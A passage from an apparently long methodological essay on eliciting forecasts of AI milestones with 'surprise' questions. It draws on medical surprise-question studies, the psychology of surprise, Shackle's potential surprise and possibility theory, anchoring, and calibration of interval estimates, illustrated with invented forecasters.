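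For *Screening with the double surprise question to predict deterioration and death*, Veldhoven, Nutma and colleagues (2019) had the two doctors of a Dutch practice agree on answers for 292 patients aged 75 or over. The doctors considered survival only when death would not surprise them. They sealed the answers in an envelope, and a year later a researcher who had not seen them went through the medical records. Ermers and colleagues put the same pair of questions to doctors about 379 Dutch cancer outpatients, in a study whose figures Gupta and colleagues tabulate. (The last entry in the cancer column below comes from subtracting their figures.)

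| What would surprise the doctor | Patients aged 75 or over | Cancer outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 12 months | 131, of whom 2 died (2%) | 191, of whom 15 died (8%) |
| Neither outcome | 139, of whom 14 died (10%) | 105, of whom 42 died (40%) |
| Survival beyond 12 months | 22, of whom 10 died (45%) | 83, of whom 61 died (73%) |

Neither outcome would have surprised the doctors for 48% of the older patients and 28% of the cancer patients. This is encouraging for the surprise interview. If the doctors had used a 50% threshold for both questions, the middle row would have had almost no patients, just as there would be almost no years between Ines's edges. So when doctors judge real patients, at least one of their two thresholds must often be well below 50%.

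The table can't show which one, because these doctors gave no percentages. White and colleagues collected data that would settle it, because their doctors answered both questions and gave a probability for each invented patient. They wrote that they would report the answers about survival elsewhere, but a search found no such report.

The bottom row is less encouraging, because 12 of the 22 older patients whose survival would have surprised their doctors were still alive a year later. With so few patients, the true death rate could be anywhere from 24% to 68%, but even at 68%, nearly a third would survive. Among the cancer patients, 27% survived. If AI forecasters answer the delay question in the same way, milestones will quite often not have been reached by their latest dates.

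### How often the surprising deaths happened

Researchers have far more evidence on the question about death alone. Van Lummel and colleagues pooled 59 studies with 88,268 answers. Doctors and nurses had said "not surprised" for 71.4% of the patients who died within the period and "surprised" for 74.0% of those who lived. Gupta and colleagues pooled 56 groups totaling 68,829 patients, and both figures were 69%. In their data, 40% of the patients with a "not surprised" answer died, compared with 11% of those with a "surprised" answer.

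The averages hide large differences between studies, partly because the result depends on how ill the patients are. Using their pooled rates, van Lummel and colleagues calculated that about 13% of the "not surprised" group will die within the period if 5% of all patients do, and about 48% if 25% of all patients do. *The 'Surprise' Question in Haemato-Oncology* reports that, among patients whose doctors said "not surprised", 30 of 50 with solid cancers died within a year, but only 12 of 31 with blood diseases did.

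These death rates depend on both a doctor's threshold, θ, and the errors in the doctor's probabilities, so they can't measure θ alone, but they do rule out some combinations of the two. If doctors had accurate probabilities and said "not surprised" only above 50%, more than half of the "not surprised" patients would die in every population. In the Dutch practice, 15% did. Either those doctors thought their older patients were much more likely to die than they were, or they used a threshold far below 50%. The lower threshold seems more likely, since doctors are thought to overestimate survival. It would mean that these doctors applied the question to real patients more as its designers intended than the doctors in the six-country study did to invented ones.

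Marta's interviewer repeats the question with a different deadline, which few medical studies do. Kim and colleagues (2022) used three deadlines in a South Korean study of 130 cancer inpatients, which also appears in the tables of Gupta and colleagues.

| Deadline | Death would not surprise | Death would surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20 patients, 7 died (35%) | 110 patients, 8 died (7%) |
| 21 days | 54 patients, 37 died (69%) | 76 patients, 33 died (43%) |
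| 42 days | 100 patients, 87 died (87%) | 30 patients, 19 died (63%) |

With later deadlines, the doctors said "not surprised" about more patients, which is how the arrival question is supposed to work. But the patients died sooner than the doctors' answers implied. By 42 days, most of the patients whose deaths by then would have surprised the doctors had died. A forecaster who made the same mistake about a fast-moving technology would give earliest dates that were too late. The patients were very ill, and 106 had died by the last deadline, so the size of the error may not be typical.

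Two doctors can also disagree about the same patient. In *Observational study of agreement between attending and trainee physicians*, Yarnell, Jewell and colleagues (2021) put the 12-month question separately to the senior doctor and the trainee responsible for each of 546 patients in seven Canadian hospitals. The two gave the same answer for about three patients in four. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, the senior doctor was more than twice as likely as the trainee to be the one who would not be surprised.

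After a year, 38% of the patients whose fate the researchers could confirm had died. The estimated chance of death was 57% when both doctors had said "not surprised" and 8.3%, or about one in twelve, when both had said "surprised". Two matching answers are therefore informative, although some deaths would still have surprised both doctors. Nobody asked the doctors for a percentage, so when they disagreed, the study can't show whether they estimated the risk differently or had different thresholds for surprise. An analyst has the same problem when two AI forecasters give different windows.

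### When equally unlikely events surprise differently

So far, θ has been a probability that stays the same for each person across questions. Psychologists have some evidence that surprise is closely linked to probability. In an experiment by Reisenzein (2000), people answered multiple-choice questions, said how confident they were, and then learned the right answers. Maguire, Maguire and Keane report in *Making Sense of Surprise* that participants' surprise closely followed the confidence they had stated.

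Teigen and Keren (2003) found a case where lower probability did not mean greater surprise. They described a 5,000-metre race with two laps to go and asked people how likely a runner called Erik was to win, and how surprised they would be if he did. One group read that all the runners were in a pack. Another read that Erik was second, behind a single leader, with everyone else far back.

| Erik's position | Mean probability that he wins | Mean surprise if he wins (out of 5) |
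|---|---|---|
| In the pack | 14.1% | 3.96 |
| Second behind one leader | 37.4% | 4.16 |

Erik's win was more than twice as likely when he was second as when he was in the pack, yet people rated it slightly more surprising. Teigen and Keren explained this with the *contrast hypothesis*, which holds that surprise depends on how far an outcome falls short of some more strongly expected one. When Erik is second, people expect the leader to win, and Erik's win contradicts that. When he is in the pack, people don't expect any particular winner, so his win contradicts little. Teigen and Keren also varied the contrast in other ways, such as making the outcome more novel, and greater contrast went with greater surprise each time. The race ratings differed by only 0.2 points, though, so the safest conclusion is that more than doubling the probability did not reduce surprise.

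The hypothesis gives another reason not to ask about single years. On the probability reading, arrival in any single year would surprise Ines, but on the contrast reading it might not, because each year is like a runner in the pack. This effect should matter less for the arrival question, which has only two outcomes, "happened by then" and "not happened by then", so the less likely one is, the more strongly she expects the other.

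Even with only two outcomes, people can find one event more surprising than another that they consider about equally unlikely. Maguire and colleagues gave 84 Irish students several descriptions of the weather and asked about rain the next day. In one, it rains one day a week. In another, an area of high pressure is bringing clear, sunny conditions. The students rated rain about equally unlikely in both cases, at 15% and 16%, but their average surprise was 2.6 out of 7 in the first and 5.2 in the second. The researchers had excluded 23 students who gave rain more than a 20% chance in the "one day a week" case, which kept the average probability for that case low. The exclusions don't explain why surprise was twice as high in the second case among the students who remained.

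Maguire and colleagues argue that people are surprised when they have trouble fitting an event into their understanding of the situation. When it rains, someone who knows only that it rains one day a week can easily account for it, but someone who has heard a detailed forecast of sunshine has to work out what went wrong. In a separate experiment that tested contrast directly, contrast was not associated with surprise.

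An earlier paper, *Understanding Surprise* (Maguire, Maguire and Keane, 2007), found that an explanation can make an ending less surprising even when it makes the ending less probable. Students read stories and rated how surprising the endings were. In one story, Anna sets her alarm for 7 a.m. before a job interview. One group read only that the alarm failed to ring. Another read that the batteries had run out and the alarm failed to ring, which is less probable because two things have to happen instead of one. Across all the stories, students who were given an explanation rated their surprise at 2.88 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.52 for those given none. Students who had to think of an explanation themselves averaged 3.35, which was not significantly different from the group given none.

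Later work by some of the same researchers develops this view. *Why some surprises are more surprising than others* (2015) reports eight experiments on the idea that surprise is a person's sense of how hard an event is to explain. In *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues argue that a surprising event undermines the model a person was using. Marta gave much the same reason for choosing 2036 as her late edge.

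This makes it hard to give each person a single θ. Marta has a detailed picture of why robots fail, down to the wet onion, so an early success would be hard for her to explain. A forecaster who knows only that AI milestones arrive at irregular intervals might give the same probability for 2028 and not be surprised by a success. Marta might also use one threshold for robot hands and another for theorem-proving software, where she has no such picture. An interviewer who asks "Would you be surprised if someone had invented a better gripper and a robot had passed by 2028?" will probably hear "no" more often than one who leaves out the gripper, although the event that includes the gripper is less likely.

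### Whether the medical figures carry over to technology

A doctor's answer of "not surprised" may lead to a referral or a hard conversation, and White and colleagues suspect that doctors' answers partly reflect how willing they are to refer patients and what they think palliative care is for. Marta's answer has no such consequences. Doctors also see many similar patients and learn what happened to them, while a forecaster sees each AI milestone arrive at most once. A doctor may therefore expect an occasional death among patients of a certain kind, just as the students who heard that it rains one day a week could expect occasional rain.

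These differences are good reasons not to use 50% or 36% in an analysis of AI windows. Even within medicine, doctors seem to have interpreted the same question differently for invented and real patients. The variation between people is more likely to carry over to AI forecasts. Doctors share a profession, a purpose and a fixed deadline, yet their thresholds had a standard deviation of 22.7 points, and more than half of them contradicted themselves. People forecasting technology have less in common, and nothing in the evidence suggests they would agree more on what "surprised" means.

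### A proposed correction

An interviewer could measure each forecaster's threshold for surprise before converting their earliest and latest dates into probabilities. No published test of this proposal has turned up. The proposal adapts the calculation in White and colleagues' protocol, which required doctors to estimate the probabilities themselves. Here the interviewer supplies them, so Marta still never has to name a percentage.

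The interviewer first prepares about twenty short cases with known probabilities between, say, 2% and 60%. For example: "Of a hundred past engineering projects like this one, fifteen succeeded within three years. Would you be surprised if this one did?" The cases should come in random order and resemble the milestone as closely as possible. Draws from a bag of coloured balls would probably produce too little surprise, given the results about rain. A second set of cases should ask about projects that still haven't succeeded, because the thresholds for arrivals and delays may differ.

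For each set, the interviewer finds the lowest probability at which the forecaster was not surprised and the highest at which they were. The interviewer takes the midpoint between the two as the estimate of θ. The protocol uses the higher one as the threshold, but a single careless answer can move it a long way. For the doctor in the protocol who wavered between 30% and 60%, the estimate would be 45% instead of 60%.

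Suppose Marta's threshold is 25% for both arrivals and delays. Her window of 2029 to 2036 means a 25% chance by the end of 2029 and a 75% chance by the end of 2036. Farid, another invented forecaster, has a threshold of 5% and gives a window of 2029 to 2045, which means a 5% chance by the end of 2029 and a 95% chance by the end of 2045. To compare the two forecasts, the analyst can fit a log-normal curve to each pair of points, counting years from the end of 2026, and read off the years at which each curve reaches 10% and 90%.

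| | Window | Threshold | 10% to 90% on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 2029 to 2036 | 25% | 2028 to 2044 |
| Farid | 2029 to 2045 | 5% | 2030 to 2042 |

Farid's window is about twice as long as Marta's, but after the correction he is more certain than she is. They also no longer agree on how soon a robot cook could arrive, since Marta's probability of one by the end of 2029 is five times Farid's.

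The corrected dates are only as accurate as the measured thresholds, which will be imprecise for people whose answers vary widely. If Marta's threshold could be anywhere from 15% to 35%, her curve could reach 90% in any year from 2038 to 2067. If Farid's could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, the year for his curve would vary only between 2040 and 2044. The correction fails when the threshold is close to 50%, because the earliest and latest dates then mark nearly the same point on the curve. An interviewer who finds such a threshold should switch to "very surprised" and measure the threshold for that phrase before asking about dates.

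## Surprise as a scale of its own

Measuring Marta's threshold only makes sense if her surprise depends on a probability. The economist G. L. S. Shackle thought that surprise could instead measure how hard a person finds it to believe that an outcome could happen. He argued that business people judge outcomes this way when they choose between projects they can try only once.

### Potential surprise

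Marta's interview fits well with the account of expectation in *Expectation in Economics* (Shackle, 1949), in which a person imagines a situation, attaches a future date to it, and places it on a scale of belief. In a later encyclopedia article, *Economic Expectations*, Shackle explained this scale, which he called *potential surprise*. It runs from zero, for outcomes that seem perfectly possible, to a maximum, for outcomes the person rejects as impossible. A person can give an outcome zero without expecting it, so Marta can give zero both to a robot cook by the end of 2032 and to no robot cook by then.

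Probabilities don't allow this, because they have to add up to one. Tomas has a hundred counters, and if somebody points out a route to the robot cook that he had overlooked, he can only give it counters by taking them from other outcomes. Shackle called such a measure "distributional". Degrees of potential surprise are independent of one another, so Marta can add an outcome to her list without changing her other answers, and she never has to claim the list is complete.

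Shackle also doubted that a probability means much for something that happens once. We can use a record of past coin tosses to estimate how many of the next thousand will land heads. No one can build such a record for a new business, because taxes, fashions and technology would change long before anyone could found the same firm often enough to count the successes. He wrote that a personal probability for such a venture "apes the gestures but altogether lacks the meaning of statistical probability".

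That goes too far, because Tomas's forecasts of one-off events can still be well or badly calibrated as a group. Shackle's point about incomplete lists is harder to answer, since Tomas has no good way to decide how many counters to set aside for things he hasn't thought of.

### The larger-of-two rule

Lotfi Zadeh introduced *possibility theory* in 1978, and it gives Shackle's idea a formal version. Each event A has a *possibility*, Π(A), between 0 for impossible and 1 for entirely possible. Potential surprise is then 1 − Π(A). The theory has two main rules:

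- Π(A or B) = the larger of Π(A) and Π(B)
- N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

N(A) is the *necessity* of A, which is how surprising it would be if A failed to happen. The theory also assumes that at least one outcome on the list is entirely possible. It follows that either A or its opposite must have a possibility of 1, and both may. (Shackle didn't want to assume a complete list, but a forecaster can add a box for "anything else" and call it entirely possible, which takes nothing away from the other boxes.)

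Suppose a furniture company offers a prize for the first robot to assemble a flat-pack wardrobe from the printed instructions. The prize opens in January 2027 and closes in December 2031, so a robot wins it in one of five years or never. Olga, another invented forecaster, says how possible she finds each of the six outcomes.

| | Possibility | Surprise if won then | Surprise if won by the end of the year | Surprise if still not won |
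|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2028 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2029 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2031 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Never | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |

The first two columns are her own judgments, and the rest follow from the rules. "Won by the end of 2028" means "won in 2027 or in 2028", so its possibility is the larger of 0.2 and 0.5, and its surprise is 0.5. "Still not won by the end of 2030" leaves 2031 and never, with possibilities of 0.7 and 0.6, so its surprise is 0.3, which is also the necessity of a win by the end of 2030. Neither a win by the end of 2029 nor the lack of one would surprise her at all.

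If Olga answers "surprised" whenever her surprise is above zero, her early edge is 2029 and her late edge is 2030. The single-year question gives the same early edge. Her surprise at a win by the end of year t equals her smallest surprise at a win in any single year up to t, so both first fall to her threshold or below in the same year. This is true for any threshold. If she answered "surprised" only above 0.5, both questions would give an early edge of 2028.

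The single-year question would even have an advantage under this rule, because it would show the gap in Bruno's forecast. He would call a breakthrough unsurprising in years 2 to 5, then surprising in each later year until year 25.

### Surprise as a function of probability

Formal theories of surprise often start from probability instead. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi et al., 2022) compares the measures that brain researchers use. One of the best known is *information content*, −log p, where p is the probability of the event. In base 10, a certain event scores 0, heads on a fair coin scores 0.3, two heads in a row score 0.6, and an event with one chance in ten scores 1.

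Information content depends only on probability, so a threshold for one is equivalent to a threshold for the other. Anyone surprised by scores above 0.7 is surprised by probabilities below 20%. An event and its opposite can't both score zero, because they can't both be certain. Information content also can't explain Maguire and colleagues' finding that equally unlikely rain can be more or less surprising.

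Tomas spreads his hundred counters over the wardrobe prize and uses a threshold of 20%.

| | Probability in that year | Information content | Probability by the end of the year | Information content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 1.40 | 4% | 1.40 |
| 2028 | 8% | 1.10 | 12% | 0.92 |
| 2029 | 12% | 0.92 | 24% | 0.62 |
| 2030 | 22% | 0.66 | 46% | 0.34 |
| 2031 | 14% | 0.85 | 60% | 0.22 |
| Never | 40% | 0.40 | | |

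His early edge is 2029 on the arrival question but 2030 on the single-year question. On the probability reading, the arrival question never gives a later date than the single-year question, because the probability of a win by the end of a year includes the probability of a win in that year. It gives an earlier date whenever the combined probability over several years reaches the threshold before the probability for any single year does. If the yearly chance is lower, as it is for Ines, the single-year question may give no date.

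The two rules nearly agree when one outcome is far more likely than the other. If 2027 has a probability of 0.01% and 2028 has 10%, the total is 10.01%, barely more than the larger figure. If both have 10%, the total is 20%, twice as much as either. Neighbouring years usually have similar probabilities in AI forecasts, so the choice of rule matters a lot there.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

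Researchers could test the rules by giving forecasters several milestones and randomly choosing, for each person and milestone, whether to ask the single-year or the arrival question. Afterwards, everyone would spread a hundred counters over the years to show how they divide each milestone's probability. Only milestones with probability spread over many years can distinguish the two rules. If forecasters give clearly earlier dates to the arrival question for these milestones, they are adding up probabilities. If the dates match, the larger-of-two rule fits better.

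The wording needs care, because people who hear "in 2029" as "by 2029" would give matching dates under either rule. The interviewer could point to one box on a calendar and say "in this year, and not before". A second check would split the years into months. Under the larger-of-two rule, an unsurprising year must contain at least one unsurprising month, whereas on the probability reading every month in it could be a surprise.

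The arrival question might also give *later* dates, which would contradict both rules. This could happen if people treat a single year like a runner in the pack in Teigen and Keren's race, but compare "by the end of 2028" with "not yet", which they expect much more strongly.

Go and Anderson ran a similar comparison with colours instead of years. Their experiments use the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking theory*, which is related to possibility theory. Spohn's *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* begins its survey of such measures with Shackle. Degrees of disbelief in ranking theory run from zero to infinity, and the degree for "A or B" is the smaller of the degrees for A and B. This is the larger-of-two rule restated in terms of surprise.

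In the last of five experiments in *Behavioural and theoretical support for ranking theory as an alternative model* (Go and Anderson, 2024), 291 students considered an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that were black or yellow in unknown proportions. They said how surprised they would be to draw red, black, "red or yellow", and "black or yellow". They also considered an urn of 1,000 balls, with one red, two black or yellow, and 997 green. Average surprise did not differ detectably among the four draws.

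This is what the larger-of-two rule predicts if the single colours are equally surprising. If surprise followed information content, "black or yellow" should have scored 0.18 in the first urn and red 0.48. But the scale had no upper limit, so a few very large answers could have hidden a real difference.

The result also doesn't rule out a threshold. Someone with a threshold of 20% would find all four draws from the first urn unsurprising and all four from the second surprising. An urn with ten colours in equal numbers would be a better test. The same person should be surprised by red, at 10%, but not by "red, blue or green", at 30%. Under the larger-of-two rule, both draws should get the same answer.

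Go and Anderson designed the experiment to study a well-known inconsistency in how people bet. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In repeated bets, 31.3% of the students showed this pattern, but only 8.6% showed it in their grades of surprise. This suggests the students graded surprise fairly consistently, but it doesn't favor either rule, because the pattern would violate both.

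Their other experiments are better evidence on whether surprise depends on probability. Some questions resembled forecasts, such as how surprised a student would be if a property in Toronto were worth less in five years than it is now. The students also filled in a ten-by-ten grid to show how common they thought each outcome was. The published paper describes a logarithmic relationship between surprise and probability, but according to a poster by Go and Anderson, that relationship accounted for only 3.9% of the variation in the everyday questions. Answers of "not surprising" came with probabilities across the whole range from 0 to 1.

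The relationship was much closer in a game of hide-and-seek, where students could learn how often a computer opponent used each of three rooms. It accounted for 55.4% of the variation there. This fits Shackle's distinction between events that people can count and events that happen once. However, the game included rooms that the opponent always or never used, and such extreme cases make a relationship look stronger. Students in both settings also chose their own units, so one person's 4 might mean the same as another's 50.

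Research on the *conjunction fallacy*, the common error of judging "A and B" to be more likely than one of the two events alone, gives Shackle some support. Fisk and Pidgeon (1998), in *Conditional probabilities, potential surprise, and the conjunction fallacy*, found that people made the error more often when one event raised the chance of the other, but that the size of the increase made no difference. Fisk and Pidgeon argue that potential surprise can account for this pattern, but they studied judgments about "A and B", while the arrival question depends on judgments about "A or B".

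Until someone compares the two questions on dates, interviewers should keep using the arrival question, since it gives a usable early edge under either rule. The correction for individual thresholds is less safe, because if surprise isn't a function of probability, the interviewer can still measure a θ in practice cases but can't use it to turn Marta's dates into percentages.

### What a window cannot price

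Suppose a ticket pays £100 if a robot wins the wardrobe prize by the end of 2029. Tomas, who gives this a 24% chance, would consider £24 a fair price. Olga considers both outcomes entirely possible, which isn't enough to determine a fair price.

Some theorists connect the two scales by treating necessity as the lowest probability a person could reasonably hold and possibility as the highest. Olga's fair price could then be at most £50 for a win by the end of 2028, anywhere from £0 to £100 for a win by the end of 2029, and at least £30 for a win by the end of 2030. The probability of a win within her window of 2029 to 2030 would be at least 30%, because the least surprising outcome outside it has a surprise of 0.3. Ranges this wide are of little use to an insurer, and the usual ways of scoring forecasts also require a definite probability.

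Without definite probabilities, people also can't calculate expected values, which multiply each gain or loss by its probability and add up the results. Shackle didn't regret this, because only one outcome can come true and he doubted that an average of them all was relevant to a decision made once. He proposed that people compare plans by one gain and one loss each, the ones that attract the most attention because they are both large and believable. A firm that employs furniture fitters might lose most if a robot won in 2027, but Olga finds that hard to believe. A win in 2029 would cost the firm less but wouldn't surprise her at all, so the firm might plan around that loss instead.

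This approach discards information the firm may need. As long as Olga found the loss in 2029 entirely possible, it would get the same attention whether its probability were 5% or 50%. If she can tell those two cases apart, she should say so, but she can't do that with a window alone.

But Marta may not be able to tell them apart. If the interviewer insists on a percentage, she will probably make one up, and an analyst may then use it to calculate an expected cost to the nearest thousand pounds. Her window is a weaker claim, but it may be all she can honestly give, and for some purposes it is enough. *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* proposes Shackle's theory as a basis for scenario planning, in which planners prepare for several different futures and can begin by asking which ones are believable. An insurer setting a premium still needs a probability,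 and if Marta can't give one, someone else will have to choose it and take responsibility for it.

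## How the order and form of the questions move the dates

Marta's interviewer started at 2027 for both questions and moved to later years. If the interviewer had started at 2060 and worked backwards, Marta might have given different earliest and latest dates, even with the same beliefs. Psychologists call this kind of effect *anchoring*. Once people have considered a number, their estimates tend to stay too close to it.

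*Anchoring and Adjustment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Students who saw "1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8" gave a median estimate of 512 for the product, while students who saw the numbers in reverse order gave 2,250. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman expected students to multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upwards. Both groups adjusted far too little, and the group with the smaller starting number gave the lower estimate.

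### Which end the search starts from

*The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) proposes that people adjust too little because they start from a value that comes to mind and stop at the first one that seems plausible. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka might start from 0°C, where water freezes, and move down until a temperature sounds cold enough. Simmons et al. (2010) add that most people find a wide range of values plausible, so they settle near whichever end of that range they reach first.

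Marta also has to settle on her edges, and she may be unsure of them. Suppose any year from 2028 to 2031 would feel right to her as the early edge, and any year from 2034 to 2042 as the late edge. If she stops at the first year that feels right, the window she gives depends on where she starts.

| Where the search starts | Early edge | Late edge | Years in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year, moving later | 2028 | 2034 | 7 |
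| The far future, moving earlier | 2031 | 2042 | 12 |
| A best guess of 2032, moving outwards | 2031 | 2034 | 4 |
| Next year for the early edge and the far future for the late edge, moving inwards | 2028 | 2042 | 15 |

Her actual interview followed the first row, so on this account both of her edges came out on the early side.

She might also make the opposite mistake. After answering "of course not" for eight different years, she could give the same answer for 2034 and 2036 out of habit. A search that moves toward later dates would then set the late edge too late. We can't tell from anchoring experiments which mistake is more likely, because their participants usually name one number instead of answering a long series of similar questions.

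Anchoring is well established, but Epley and Gilovich's explanation of it is less secure. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two attempts to replicate their work. One found evidence against the idea that warning people helps them adjust further from their own starting values. The other confirmed that anchoring is robust but advised caution about the factors that supposedly strengthen or weaken it.

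Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that people who have less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor. They ran four studies with 898 participants in total. In the first, 180 people estimated river lengths after seeing a hint of about half or twice the true length. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer after the high hints than after the low ones. Participants with a two-minute limit worked about twice as fast as the others, but the hints did not affect them significantly more. They also didn't report feeling more rushed, which makes this a weak test. The other three studies found no effect of time either.

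In the third study, people chose between two answers instead of naming a number, and the anchors had no detectable effect. This is mildly encouraging, since Marta also chooses between two answers each time. But the result may not carry over to her, because those participants were comparing the numbers of b's and d's in a grid of letters in front of them, while she is making judgments about a future year such as 2036.

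The last year on the interviewer's list could matter as well. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, asked 1,165 people online to predict the total points in basketball games. Each person saw an expert prediction, such as 206 points, and could adjust it by at most six points plus the last digit of their phone number, so everyone could see that the limit was arbitrary. People who could adjust by at most 6 points used the full 6 points 44% of the time, while people who could adjust by up to 15 points adjusted by 6 or more 57% of the time.

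Lewis and colleagues think that people avoid answers that feel extreme, and that a move of 6 points feels more extreme when it is the largest allowed. In another experiment, everyone saw the same row of numbers and only the answers they could choose differed. The effect remained, so it can't have come from people anchoring on the ends of the scale.

By the same reasoning, 2036 would feel extreme on a list that stops at 2040 and ordinary on one that runs to 2100. The early questions may have a similar effect. In the last of their seven studies, Lewis and colleagues found that people adjusted less from a starting value after considering whether the answer lay within a small distance of it. An interviewer who begins by asking about the end of next year is asking about a small distance from the present, which might make ten years feel extreme.

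### Best guesses and absurd ranges

*Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) quotes an example in which an imaginary person wants a range that is 98% certain to contain the number of foreign cars imported into the United States in 1968. The person starts from the country's population, works through several rough assumptions to reach 900,000, then adds and subtracts a few hundred thousand to get the range. Any of the assumptions could be badly wrong, but the range barely allows for that.

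Block and Harper found that people gave better ranges when they stated a best guess first, which shouldn't happen if people always produce ranges in the way just described. Their volunteers, mostly psychology students, gave ranges for unfamiliar quantities such as the area of Singapore. Some wrote down a best guess first, some didn't, and some saw another participant's guess. The table shows the share of ranges that contained the true value.

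| Experiment | Confidence requested | No guess | Own guess written down | Someone else's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 34.6% | 46.1% | |
| 3 | 50% | | 41.7% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 35.0% | 46.7% | 32.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.5% | 43.8% | |
| 6 | 90% | 34.8% | 45.2% | 30.8% |

(The last row leaves out people who also rated their own ability.)

People who wrote down a guess did about ten percentage points better than people who made none. Keeping a guess in mind without writing it down didn't help, with a hit rate of 35.0%. Writing down a guess may help because it reminds people how little they know. People rated their ability to estimate the quantity at 3.5 out of 10 after writing down their own guess, 4.3 with no guess, and 5.1 after seeing someone else's.

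Marta's window may therefore be wider than the one in the third row of her table, at least if she writes down her own best guess. The interviewer should still avoid mentioning anybody else's date, because other people's guesses pulled the middle of the participants' ranges towards them, even though the instructions said participants could ignore those guesses. Most AI forecasters have already read many other people's dates, and an interviewer can't undo that.

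Douglas Hubbard, who trains people to make estimates, recommends starting with an absurdly wide range, perhaps from minus infinity to plus infinity, and removing the values you know to be highly unlikely or impossible. *How to calibrate your confidence intervals*, a LessWrong post about his book, describes this as his *absurdity test*. For the robot cook, the interviewer would ask the arrival question about next year and move later, then ask the delay question about 2126 and move earlier. This is the last row of Marta's table, and it gives the widest window. Since people usually give ranges that are too narrow, erring on the wide side might help.

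According to the post, Hubbard's training can make 90% of people almost perfect estimators within half a day. The training combines the absurdity test with imaginary bets, listing pros and cons, and repeated practice, so the 90% figure doesn't show how much the test contributes.

### Naming a range or judging one

When people give a range they are 90% sure of, it typically contains the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. Telling them about the problem helps a little. Block and Harper describe a study by Alpert and Raiffa in which people's 50% ranges contained the true value about 33% of the time. This rose to 43% after they were given feedback and urged to spread their extreme values.

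The percentage in the question has little effect on the width of the range. When Block and Harper asked for 50% ranges for unfamiliar quantities, without asking for a best guess, the upper limit was on average 3.3 to 4.0 times the lower one. When they asked other people for 90% ranges, the ratio was 3.5 to 3.9. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a related result by Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), who asked people for ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain, at a certainty of, say, 90%. People then estimated that their ranges would contain the true value only about half the time.

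People don't seem to use percentages when they set limits, which is a reason to leave them out of the interview. If "50%" and "90%" produce nearly the same range, "mildly surprised" and "very surprised" might too.

Asking for each limit separately helps more. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports that Soll and Klayman (2004) compared a single request for an 80% range with two requests, one for a value that people were 90% sure was below the truth and one for a value they were 90% sure was above it. Both versions describe the same range, with a 10% chance that the truth lies on each side, but people were less overconfident with two requests. In one comparison of this kind, 39% of the ranges contained the truth with a single request and 57% with two.

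Hu and Simmons (2023) call the improvement in Soll and Klayman's work slight, and even 57% is well short of 80%. They also report Soll and Klayman's explanation that people who consider the two limits separately have to search their knowledge twice and so find a wider range of evidence. Marta similarly thought about wet onions when she considered early arrival, and about ten more years of funding when she considered delay.

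People do better still when they are given a range instead of having to produce one. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely a given range was to contain the answer. People had been clearly overconfident when they produced the same ranges for a stated probability.

Judging values supplied by someone else can even make people underconfident. Block and Harper describe an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for 10th and 90th percentiles of quantities such as the Dow Jones average on a future date. Outcomes this group rated 10% likely happened 24% of the time, so their 80% ranges contained the truth only 52% of the time. A second group received the first group's median answers and judged the odds that the true value lay beyond them. Outcomes this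 group rated 34% likely on average happened only 26% of the time, so their judgments were too close to even odds.

Another format asks for probabilities over a full set of ranges, as Tomas did when he spread his counters over a row of boxes. In a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran divided all the possible values into intervals and asked people to give each one a probability, adding up to 100%. When the same people used several formats, the ranges Haran derived from these probabilities contained the truth significantly more often than 90% ranges or separate 5th and 95th percentiles did.

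In the last format, the percentage comes at the end. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then said how confident they were in the range. The 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, an overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (margin of error 3.5 to 20.3). This overconfidence was described in the study as substantially lower than in earlier work.

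This last format is the closest to the surprise interview, because both use an everyday word to set the two limits. Marta also gives each limit separately, as in Soll and Klayman's version, and judges values that someone else supplies, as Winman, Hansson and Juslin's participants did. The interview is least like Haran's format, since Marta never divides her probability among all the years. Each of the three resemblances suggests that her window should be wider, and contain the truth more often, than a range she named in one go.

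The comparison is imperfect, though, because the people who judged ranges could answer with any probability, while Marta can only say which side of her surprise threshold a year falls on. The interviewer then uses her answers to produce a range. None of these experiments shows whether that range would be as well calibrated as people's judgments of ranges or as badly calibrated as the ranges they produce themselves.

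The interviewer could at least have the forecaster check her finished range. *How to Measure Anything*, another summary of Hubbard's book, describes a test in which she would choose between winning $1,000 if the truth lies in her 90% range and winning $1,000 if a spinning dial lands on a slice that covers 90% of the dial. If she prefers the dial, she should widen her range.

Marta could choose between betting on her window and betting that she will draw a winning counter from a bag of a hundred. The interviewer would change the number of winning counters until she doesn't mind which bet she takes. If that happens at 60, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the robot cook will arrive within her window. She never has to name a percentage, and the interviewer can use this to check any probability calculated from her threshold.

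### Widening a window afterwards

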